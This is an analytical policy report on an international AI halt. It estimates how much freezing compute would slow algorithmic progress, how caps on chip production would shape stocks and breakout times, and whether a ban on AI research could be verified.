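AI developers use chips for research as well as for training finished models. To find out whether a new method works, they train models with and without it and compare the results. If compute stopped growing, they could no longer run more and larger experiments each year, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly than they have in the past. The main empirical dispute over whether a halt needs a research ban is how large this slowdown would be. If it were large enough, a compute cap could last for decades without a research ban.

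The answer depends on whether the limit applies to each training run or to the total number of chips. The draft treaties cap each run and let developers carry out any number of runs below 10²² FLOP without permission. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could complete more than 400 such runs a day. Without the research restrictions, developers could therefore still do many experiments under this kind of cap. Final training runs also use only a small part of developers' computing power. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. A freeze on the total number of chips would restrict experiments too, but developers would keep the chips they already had.

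### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop methods that are now standard. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pre-training in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and in the earlier models they built on. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including models trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded how much hardware each project used, because some methods need many chips at once but little total computation. For example, ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s but hardly any training.

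Many of these inventions took little computing power to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at half its peak speed could repeat them in less than a day.

Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap at either eight H100s or the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

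Both of these limits are stricter than those in the draft treaties. GPT-2 took on the order of 10²¹ FLOP to train, and Barnett's cap applies to the total for all the experiments behind an invention. The treaties would allow any number of runs up to ten times that size. They would also let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so researchers could have developed at least half of these methods on unmonitored hardware.

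Barnett's figures leave out a lot of compute, so they are a lower limit on what researchers used. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and other researchers often confirm a method at large scale only later. The list also omits the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything after pre-training. But the totals may still be more than researchers needed, because most of them had little reason to save compute. If it were scarce, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

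Experiments are also getting bigger. The compute used to develop each invention grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold, excluding methods that needed almost no computation. If that continued to 2028, the median invention would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, so the trend is weak evidence that future inventions will need it.

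American export controls on chips for China are closer to a real test of whether algorithms keep improving when computing power is limited. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta needed 30.8 million hours on better chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performs about as well or worse. This suggests that good algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. It is weaker evidence about a freeze on computing power, because DeepSeek was catching up with existing models. DeepSeek's chief executive also said that the company's problem was the chip bans, not a lack of money.

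### Gains that appear only at large scale

Sanderson and colleagues divide algorithmic advances into two kinds. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help large models a great deal but do little for small models, or even make them worse. The researchers compare innovations by estimating how much each one improves training efficiency.

The estimated gain, based on published results, is 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, both classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods gave much smaller gains. Rotary position embeddings, which help a model keep track of word order, gave 1.7, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, gave 1.67.

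Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Combining three compute-independent methods gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model. Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient (gains of 0.52 and 0.67) but made little difference to the larger one (0.96 and 0.93). They conclude that language models would keep improving if compute stopped growing tomorrow, although the most valuable advances tend to depend on scale.

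The experiments only weakly support this division. The combined gain from the three compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, so their benefit also seems to depend on scale, shrinking as models grow. Neither compute-dependent method produced a measured gain, yet both finished with a lower error than the unmodified larger model. By the researchers' own definition, that should have meant a gain above 1, so those two figures are hard to interpret. The researchers did not test mixture-of-experts, and two small models cannot show much about it anyway, because its greatest benefits supposedly appear above 10²³ FLOP.

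Gundlach and colleagues used even smaller models, with up to 29 million weights, but compared them across a wider range of sizes. They removed improvements one at a time from a modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would have made the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

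They then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023. At that scale they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, which depend on compute, make up 88 percent of the progress they could explain.

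This suggests that a freeze could slow progress. Developers would stop getting extra benefit from existing methods by using them in larger models, and they might overlook new methods that look useless in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, they extrapolated these figures from experiments about ten thousand times smaller, and a modest error in their estimate of how the LSTM scales would change the figures considerably. They also did not test the effect of better data, which may account for much of recent progress.

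### Inventing a method and benefiting from it

These findings mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Barnett estimated how much computing power it takes to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much a method helps at different scales. The transformer fits both accounts. It took little computing power to invent, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years as developers trained larger models. A cap on computing power at the level used for GPT-2 would have let researchers invent the transformer but denied them most of the benefit.

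Counting inventions also gives the transformer the same weight as a small change to normalisation. Weighting them by their effects would not necessarily make compute caps look better. The most valuable methods depend most on scale, but the most valuable invention on Barnett's list was also among those that needed the least compute to develop. A cap on research compute could therefore block dozens of compute-intensive improvements without stopping the most important one.

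The level of the cap also affects how much scale dependence would help a halt. The 3,360-fold gain was estimated for models trained with about 10²² FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the treaties' limit of 10²⁴. Developers could therefore keep all of that gain under the treaties and would lose only the additional benefit of training above 10²⁴. A much lower cap would take away gains that developers already have.

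In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research nonprofit Forethought uses these results to estimate a rate of algorithmic progress. It starts from estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. For models held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled only every 13 months, or grown 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold safety margin would last about seven years, compared with four if efficiency tripled annually. Forethought argues that a hard cap on training would therefore work better than MIRI assumes, and that there is less need to ban research.

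The 13-month figure is approximate and applies only at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels at 77-fold, whereas Forethought used 91-fold. Most of the progress that remains at fixed compute came from the transformer, and without it the doubling time would be far longer. A freeze therefore looks more effective in an ordinary year, but also more vulnerable to another invention like the transformer.

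These estimates measure how well a model predicts the next word, but progress in reasoning models may follow a different pattern. Developers train those models partly by reinforcing successful attempts at a problem, so the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Forethought thinks this probably makes the method depend on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. It also warns against assuming that the past is a good guide. If every increase in compute makes new algorithms worth finding, a freeze at today's level could still leave many of them unexplored.

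Progress from optimising for a particular combination of hardware and model size might run out under a freeze. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this kind of progress as a separate category. Engineers can optimise only so far for each combination, but they always have more to do because both hardware and models keep changing. If the hardware stopped changing, they would have fewer new combinations to work on.

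### Using researchers instead of chips

A company that cannot get more chips can still hire more researchers. Economists often describe this sort of trade-off with the Cobb–Douglas formula, which Whitfill and colleagues apply to AI research in an appendix:

**research effort = E¹⁻ᵃ × Lᵃ**

E is the compute available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and *a* is the weight given to researchers. For OpenAI, *a* is estimated at 0.67. If the company lost half of its experimental compute, its research effort would fall by about a fifth, because 0.5 to the power of 0.33 is about 0.8. It could make up the loss by hiring about 41 percent more researchers.

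To get from research effort to progress, the model has to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. In the long run, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then:

**growth of A = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of E + 0.67 × growth of L)**

If experimental compute triples each year and the number of staff grows 1.6-fold, as OpenAI's has, efficiency improves about 1.9-fold a year. If compute stops growing but hiring continues at the same pace, the rate eventually falls to 1.35-fold a year. A hundredfold margin would then last about 15 years instead of seven. This slowdown would take time because researchers would still be working through ideas that the existing chips let them test.

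If hiring also stopped growing, progress would continue but steadily slow down. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take twice as much effort. Algorithms that were improving threefold a year when both inputs froze would become only about 12 times as efficient over the following decade, instead of the 59,000 times they would reach if that pace continued. The figure of 12 depends heavily on how quickly ideas become harder to find, which is uncertain.

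The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that enough researchers can always make up for a lack of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a different formula, in which research with a fixed amount of compute has a maximum speed, no matter how many researchers there are. Estimates from other industries imply a maximum between 2 and 100 times the present speed. This limit would hardly matter while people do the research, because no company could hire enough of them to reach it, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems did the research instead.

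The Forethought note argues that AI research is less constrained than those estimates suggest. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Researchers might also learn what they need from small experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer experiments at close to full scale, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

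This is a reasonable objection to the idea that researchers need many near-frontier experiments. It is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, because measured efficiency could then have kept rising even if researchers were finding fewer good ideas.

### Forecasts of a freeze

The main model of Whitfill and colleagues assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, not on researchers. They measure capability by time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. If the model includes human researchers, the time horizon's growth rate would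 fall by about 45 percent instead of 50.

If compute growth slows after about 2028, as OpenAI forecasts, the model projects that AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach the same milestone at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. If compute stopped growing, the model implies that progress would eventually fade out.

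To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. That supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not show that experimental compute produces better algorithms. Compute, staff and capability all grew steadily over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate using the historical trend. Their model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more chips.

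The *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates when AI will reach milestones such as an "automated coder" that can take over all coding work. The model includes AI systems among the researchers. In 2026, during a discussion of a proposed US moratorium on new data centres, a member of the project used it to estimate what would happen if compute for experiments and training stopped growing.

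| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from automated coder to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

A freeze in 2027 slows progress towards the automated coder about fourfold. Roughly half of the slowdown comes from training runs no longer growing. The rest comes from slower research, because growth in experimental compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. Research slows only gradually, since developers keep the chips they have. Averaged over the 12 years to 2039, algorithms improve at about half their normal speed.

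By 2029, developers would have many more chips and would be only about a year away from an automated coder. A freeze at that point would delay it by about a year. No government is likely to freeze compute by the start of 2027, so the 2029 freeze may be a better guide to what a treaty could achieve. The delay depends on how close developers are to automating research when the freeze begins, so a freeze in 2029 would gain more time if AI develops more slowly than the model predicts. However, the project's mid-2026 update brought its forecasts forward slightly, which suggests that the freeze would gain less time.

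These dates depend on some very uncertain numbers. The model assumes that ten times as much experimental compute would increase research effort 2.5-fold, a figure the project based partly on interviews and surveys. Kwa also points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the forecasts are highly sensitive to how sharply time horizon growth will accelerate, and there is little evidence about that. The difference between the 2027 and 2029 freezes is easier to believe than the exact length of either delay, because developers would have more chips and less left to do by 2029.

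Taking chips away would slow AI progress much more than stopping growth in computing power. The project also used its model to estimate the effect of developers losing nine-tenths of the compute they use for research and training. After the cut, AI would progress about six times more slowly than if their compute had only stopped growing, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. For a cut two years before the automated coder, the central estimate was about five times more slowly.

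A cap on individual training runs would not necessarily produce such a cut, because developers could use the same chips for thousands of smaller experiments. Governments would have to close data centres or control what they are used for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests doing the latter by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference during a pause.

### How much time a freeze would buy

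As long as people do most of the research, a freeze on the growth of compute would probably cut the rate of algorithmic progress by about half, and by more over time. A hundredfold margin might then last seven to 15 years instead of four. That could be enough for a halt of a few years, even if research stayed legal. It would not be enough for the decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind, unless governments also cut the compute available for experiments or ideas became much harder to find. The seven-to-15-year range assumes steady progress without sudden jumps.

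Better evidence could narrow the estimate considerably. Barnett proposes interviewing researchers about their failed experiments, to learn how much compute inventions take, and weighing each invention by its effect. Researchers could also repeat Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments on newer methods, especially better data and the training of reasoning models, to see whether recent progress depends on scale as much as the transformer did. If those methods worked just as well in small models, the case for restricting research would be much stronger.

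Compute growth may also slow down without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to plan and build, and that investors will prefer to expand in stages so they can check the returns. A freeze would then delay AI by less than the forecasts above suggest, because compute would have grown more slowly anyway. A commercial slowdown would also help test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute growth. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, a cap on compute alone would look much less reliable.

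## If chips can be monitored, why limit how many are made, and could it be done?

If inspectors could find every AI chip and see what it was running, they could catch an illegal training run no matter how many chips existed. A limit on production would then be insurance in case a government expelled the inspectors, the halt ended suddenly, or some chips were missing from the register.

Governments could track new chips, cap yearly output or stop production. A cap would also need tracking, because inspectors cannot enforce a quota without counting chips. A complete stop would be easier to verify, since any new AI chip would be a violation.

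### How the stock would grow or shrink

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That stock had tripled in a year. Figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply that the five main suppliers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, factories would make about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the stock to about 53 million by the end of the year.

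It may already be larger. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the biggest sites, some still under construction, had a capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million.

Chips also wear out or become too outdated to be worth running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts their lifetime at several years and notes that the exact figure is controversial. The example below assumes five years. Of the 53 million H100-equivalents, about 33 million would date from 2026, 13 million from 2025, 5 million from 2024 and 2 million from earlier years.

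If factories make the same amount every year, the stock eventually settles at a simple product:

**stock = yearly output × lifetime**

A cap at the 2026 level of 33 million a year would therefore let the stock triple to 165 million. To hold the stock near 50 million, governments would have to cap output at about 10 million a year, less than a third of 2026 output.

The table shows the stock of chips under each policy, in millions of H100-equivalents, if the policy began in January 2027. The tracking column shows the stock if buyers keep spending as much each year as they did in 2026 and chips deliver 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, which is the historical rate according to Epoch AI.

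| End of year | Tracking only | Cap at 33 million a year | Cap at 10 million a year | No production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 96 | 86 | 63 | 53 |
| 2028 | 150 | 117 | 71 | 51 |
| 2029 | 217 | 145 | 76 | 46 |
| 2030 | 298 | 165 | 73 | 33 |
| 2031 | 388 | 165 | 50 | 0 |

The growth in the tracking column is modest by recent standards. Another year of 2.5-fold growth would add about 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027, more than all the AI chips in existence.

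Limits on production would shrink the stock of AI chips slowly because most of the chips are new. Even if factories stopped making them, the stock would fall by only about an eighth in the first three years. It would then collapse, leaving no chips even for legal uses. In practice the stock would fall later and more gradually, because owners who could not buy replacements would keep old chips running. The cap of 10 million a year would let the stock rise to 76 million before it fell back to 50 million. A government that wanted fewer chips within a year or two would have to switch off or destroy existing ones.

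### Breakout time

A smaller stock of chips lengthens the breakout time only if the defector needs more chips than it already has. An H100 running at half speed performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so 13,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of the largest recent runs, in six months.

The two countries most likely to lead a treaty have far more than that. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the total stock is 53 million H100-equivalents, the United States has about 38 million and China about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and inference. China could therefore break a halt with about three times the computing power OpenAI had then, and a limit on future production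 would not change that for several years.

A cap would matter much more if the forbidden system needed an enormous training run. Suppose it took 10³⁰ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as the largest recent runs. With 38 million H100-equivalents, the United States would need about 20 months. After five years of tracking chips without limiting production, its share of the larger stock would cut that to less than three months. After five years with a cap of 10 million a year, it would still need about 21 months. No country could devote every chip to one training run, but the ratio between the training times under the two policies would be the same if it used only a tenth of its chips.

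Better algorithms could erase most of this benefit. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for those five years, the same system would need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10³⁰. The United States could then train it in less than three days, even under the cap. A production cap is therefore most useful if research is also limited, or if freezing compute greatly slows algorithmic progress.

### Chips that escape the register

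The number of chips missing from the register will probably rise with the total. If 1 percent were missing, that would be about 530,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. By the end of 2031, it would be 3.9 million under tracking alone, but 500,000 under the cap of 10 million a year.

Losses on this scale have already happened under American export controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Buyers worldwide acquired about 5 million H100-equivalents that year, so the smuggled chips may have been as much as 2 percent of the total. Anyone with 100,000 H100s in one place could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks. There should be less smuggling under a treaty that China helped to enforce, because the Chinese government would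 be looking for smuggled chips instead of benefiting from them.

A cap would not help inspectors find the chips that people already own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Five large companies are easy to inspect, but the other 29 percent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to many smaller owners, and some of those chips could be hidden before a treaty took effect. Hidden chips still age, though, and a cap would make them harder for a secret project to replace because there would be fewer new ones to steal.

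Newer chips also reduce the power a secret cluster needs. Based on data in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, matching the computing power of 1,000 H100s takes about 3,200 of Nvidia's older A100s, which together draw 1.3 megawatts. The H100s themselves draw 0.7 megawatts. Enough of Google's TPU v6e chips, which went on sale in 2024, to match them would draw 0.4 megawatts, about a third as much as the A100s.

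Manufacturers could get round a cap on the number of chips by making each chip more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. Governments would have to set quotas in computing power instead. Even H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power, are an incomplete measure, because they count only arithmetic operations. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

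### Would a large stock cause a sudden jump?

If chips were only tracked, developers would end a five-year halt with about seven times as many chips as they had at the start. They could immediately train much larger models, which is the overhang problem. If production were capped at 10 million chips a year, they would end the halt with roughly the same number they started with.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training would lead to a sudden jump only if governments lifted it abruptly or developers evaded it, and only if developers could then catch up with where they would have been without the halt. Governments could avoid an abrupt end by raising the limit in stages. Catching up might also be slow, because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and a halt would deprive them of revenue, investment and staff.

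AI Impacts doubts that any close historical parallel exists, and other technologies offer few examples of overhang. The nearest is perhaps the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little from then until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft and then airliners. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite back to the pre-war trend.

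Most other candidates fit less well. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then sped up, but technical problems with the existing designs caused the delays, not a war or a ban. After Prohibition ended in 1933, Americans drank less alcohol than they had before it began. That suggests there was no sudden boom, but there are no good data on whether alcohol had become cheaper to make.

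These cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that an overhang is likely when the underlying technology still has buyers during a pause. Jet engines kept improving during the pause in record attempts because air forces and airlines were paying for them. AI developers are the main customers for AI chips, so a halt might slow chip production even without a cap. However, chipmakers would still have buyers, because the MIRI drafts would allow people to keep running existing models. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it.

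An overhang in chips is therefore plausible after this kind of halt, but it is a weaker reason for a cap than breakout time. Governments could avoid a jump more easily by raising the training limit slowly, whereas a defector would not wait for the limit to rise. A cap also would not reduce any overhang in ideas if algorithm research remained legal.

### Where inspectors could enforce a limit

TSMC first prints an AI chip's processor on a silicon wafer, using ASML machines that project fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips. TSMC or another firm then joins the memory to the processor, a step called advanced packaging, and assemblers build the finished chips into servers.

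Packaging and memory look like the best stages at which to count AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. A government that controlled the supply of high-bandwidth memory could limit the output of AI chips even if TSMC had spare capacity to make processors. Phones use a different type of memory, so such a limit would hardly affect them.

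Today's AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 at 700 watts and its newer B300 at 1,400, while a phone processor uses only a few watts. But the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the usual signs of an AI chip would change as designs did. Under a cap, companies would have a reason to design chips that did AI work without meeting the legal definition.

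Nvidia has done something similar under export controls. When the US government banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, the company introduced the A800 and H800, which had the same computing power but slower connections to other chips. After the government tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia introduced the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. It sold roughly 960,000 of them in 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Regulators did reduce what each chip could do, but only after closing the gap in their first definition, so a quota would need a definition that officials could revise quickly.

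The chip industry may not stay concentrated. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments delay an agreement, the more likely supply-chain bottlenecks are to loosen and hardware is to spread. New factories in more countries would give inspectors more places to visit.

### How production quotas would work

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out production quotas as part of a wider plan for pausing AI. Governments would define high-performance AI chips by their computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on standard tests. They would agree on national quotas, and each would divide its quota among its manufacturers, which would need a licence to produce above a set level. Officials could change the quotas as risks, demand for chips or stockpiles changed.

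Manufacturers would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger. To check that they stayed within their quotas, inspectors would compare these records with factory output and shipping data, and could make random visits. A company that exceeded its quota or falsified its records might be fined, lose its licence or be unable to buy design software and lithography machines such as ASML's.

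Al Ramiah and colleagues offer several precedents for limiting production. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, based on how much it expects legitimate users to need. OPEC's members coordinate how much oil they produce. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the US government paid farmers to grow less.

The drug quotas show that regulators can estimate legitimate demand and hold licensed companies to it, but a single national government enforces them. OPEC's quotas are a closer parallel to an international agreement on chips, and its members have often produced more than they promised. The quotas raise the price of oil by making it scarce, so each member can earn more by cheating. Limits on chips would create the same incentive, though cheating should be easier to detect because a handful of factories make almost all chips. As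 with the farm payments, governments could reduce the temptation by compensating chipmakers for lost sales.

Al Ramiah and colleagues name the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the members of the EU as possible quota-holders, but not China. A cap that left China out would have a serious gap.

### China's chips and the record of export controls

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes them without ASML's most advanced machines, which export controls keep out of China. According to Voronoi, Huawei sold the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of what the five main suppliers sold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

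Even so, Huawei could undermine a cap that did not include it. If it kept producing at its late-2025 rate, it would make more than half a million H100-equivalents a year. If the chips lasted five years, China would accumulate about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Huawei would also have a strong reason to expand production if the United States and Taiwan limited theirs.

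Export controls have kept China far behind in computing power but have not cut it off. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Most of this comes from domestic companies and from chips rented through the cloud. Legal imports and smuggled chips supply the rest. According to several reports that Epoch AI cites, smuggling continued through 2025, with shipments worth several billion dollars or more. But Epoch AI doubts that smugglers could bring in the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American companies.

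By early 2026 the American government had also approved exports to China of the H200, which its earlier rules had blocked, though not of the B300, which has nearly four times the processing power by MUFG's figures. A production cap would face similar pressure from companies and their governments, and would have to withstand it for decades.

This record is better evidence about tracking chips than about a cap on production. Smugglers buy chips after they leave the factory, often through intermediaries. Inspectors enforcing a cap would count chips at a few plants whose owners have much to lose, so a cap should be easier to enforce than an export ban. It would leave fewer chips to smuggle, but inspectors would still have to follow each one to its destination.

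Remote access to chips is easier to manage under a treaty than under export controls. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary would let countries outside the treaty rent chips in member states, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips for illegal training. Members could end the rentals if they proved too risky.

Dividing the quota between the United States and China would probably be harder than enforcing it. If each kept its present share of new chips, China would be agreeing to stay far behind. If they split the quota equally, American companies would have to give up most of their purchases. China might accept a smaller share in return for a guaranteed supply, since its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip trade as the American economy, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

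### What a cap would cost

Much of the world's AI compute is used for work that has little to do with building superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Smaller developers and people running freely available models probably use some of the rest. Some also goes to systems for recommending content, generating images, controlling robots and studying biology. Under a cap, these users would compete for fewer chips. Even without a cap, the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May.

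A halt would ease that shortage at first, because developers could use chips for inference that they had been using for large training runs. Under the cap of 10 million a year, the total stock would also keep growing until 2029. The shortage would worsen later if demand kept rising after the stock stopped growing.

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 percent of the world's economic output. Cutting production from 33 million to 10 million H100-equivalents would reduce that spending by about $700 billion a year if prices stayed the same. Prices would almost certainly rise, so Nvidia and other chip designers might lose much less than 70 percent of their revenue. Higher prices would give less protection to construction firms and the makers of factory equipment, whose sales depend more on volume. Ending production would put the whole $1 trillion at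 risk.

Epoch AI calculates that the worldwide total equals about 3 percent of US GDP. A cut of $700 billion would therefore equal about 2 percent. The direct loss to the American economy would be smaller, because some of the spending takes place in other countries and much of the American share goes on chips and memory made in Asia, which are imports and do not count towards domestic output. Companies could also invest some of the money elsewhere.

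A fall in share prices could add to the loss, since shareholders who felt poorer would spend less. Taiwan and South Korea would probably lose more in proportion to their size, because much of what American companies spend on imported hardware goes to Taiwanese and South Korean chip and memory makers. But a ban on training larger models would already discourage companies from building data centres, so a production cap would cause only part of the loss.

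None of these figures include what people might gain from using AI. If those gains grow as more businesses adopt the technology, people might lose little in the first few years of a cap on chip production but much more over the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need to last.

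## Can a research ban be verified, and what would it do to liberty?

Governments that agreed to stop AI research would have much less to inspect than governments that agreed to track chips, because a better training method may be a few lines of code on one person's laptop, while a chip factory is a large building with a handful of customers. The United States and China would not trust each other to comply without checks. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible measures for checking compliance but remains unsure how easy verification would be. Scher takes no position on which research a treaty should forbid.

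In November 2025, soon after publishing its treaty, MIRI admitted that it did not yet have a good definition of restricted research or a settled way to verify a ban. It was still cautiously optimistic, partly because few people had worked on the problem and there were many promising ideas to try. That is a fairly weak reason, since nobody has tested most of those ideas.

### Who might break a ban

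Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with tight security and hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might carry on with forbidden work, although such companies generally obey the law. Academics and other people with few resources might continue out of conviction, but Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI.

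Inspectors would know where to find the companies and could demand access to their offices and code, but they would have to discover a secret government project before they could inspect it. Scher thinks hidden data centres are the hardest problem, because a government could use them both to test ideas and to run AI models that help with the research.

### How many people could do the research

Verification is easier if only a few people can do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues give figures for several groups, from narrowest to broadest.

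| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People whom one laboratory head would trust to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget | Fewer than 150 |
| Researchers critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

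The laboratory head was David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research in 2025. Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by adding up the 2,708 people credited on six leading models and allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. In the 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier research.

A ban could be useful without stopping every researcher. MIRI guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate. A hundredfold safety margin would then last nearly 13 years, compared with about four if efficiency triples annually.

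Scher expects a criminal ban to achieve more than that, because offenders might go to prison, investors would take their money elsewhere, and the work would carry a social stigma. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, but calls this speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a drop to 10 percent would make the same margin last about 42 years. That might be long enough even for the halt of several decades MIRI has in mind.

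However, progress would probably fall by less than research effort. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, and those who continued might be unusually able or determined. Small groups can also make major discoveries, as when eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

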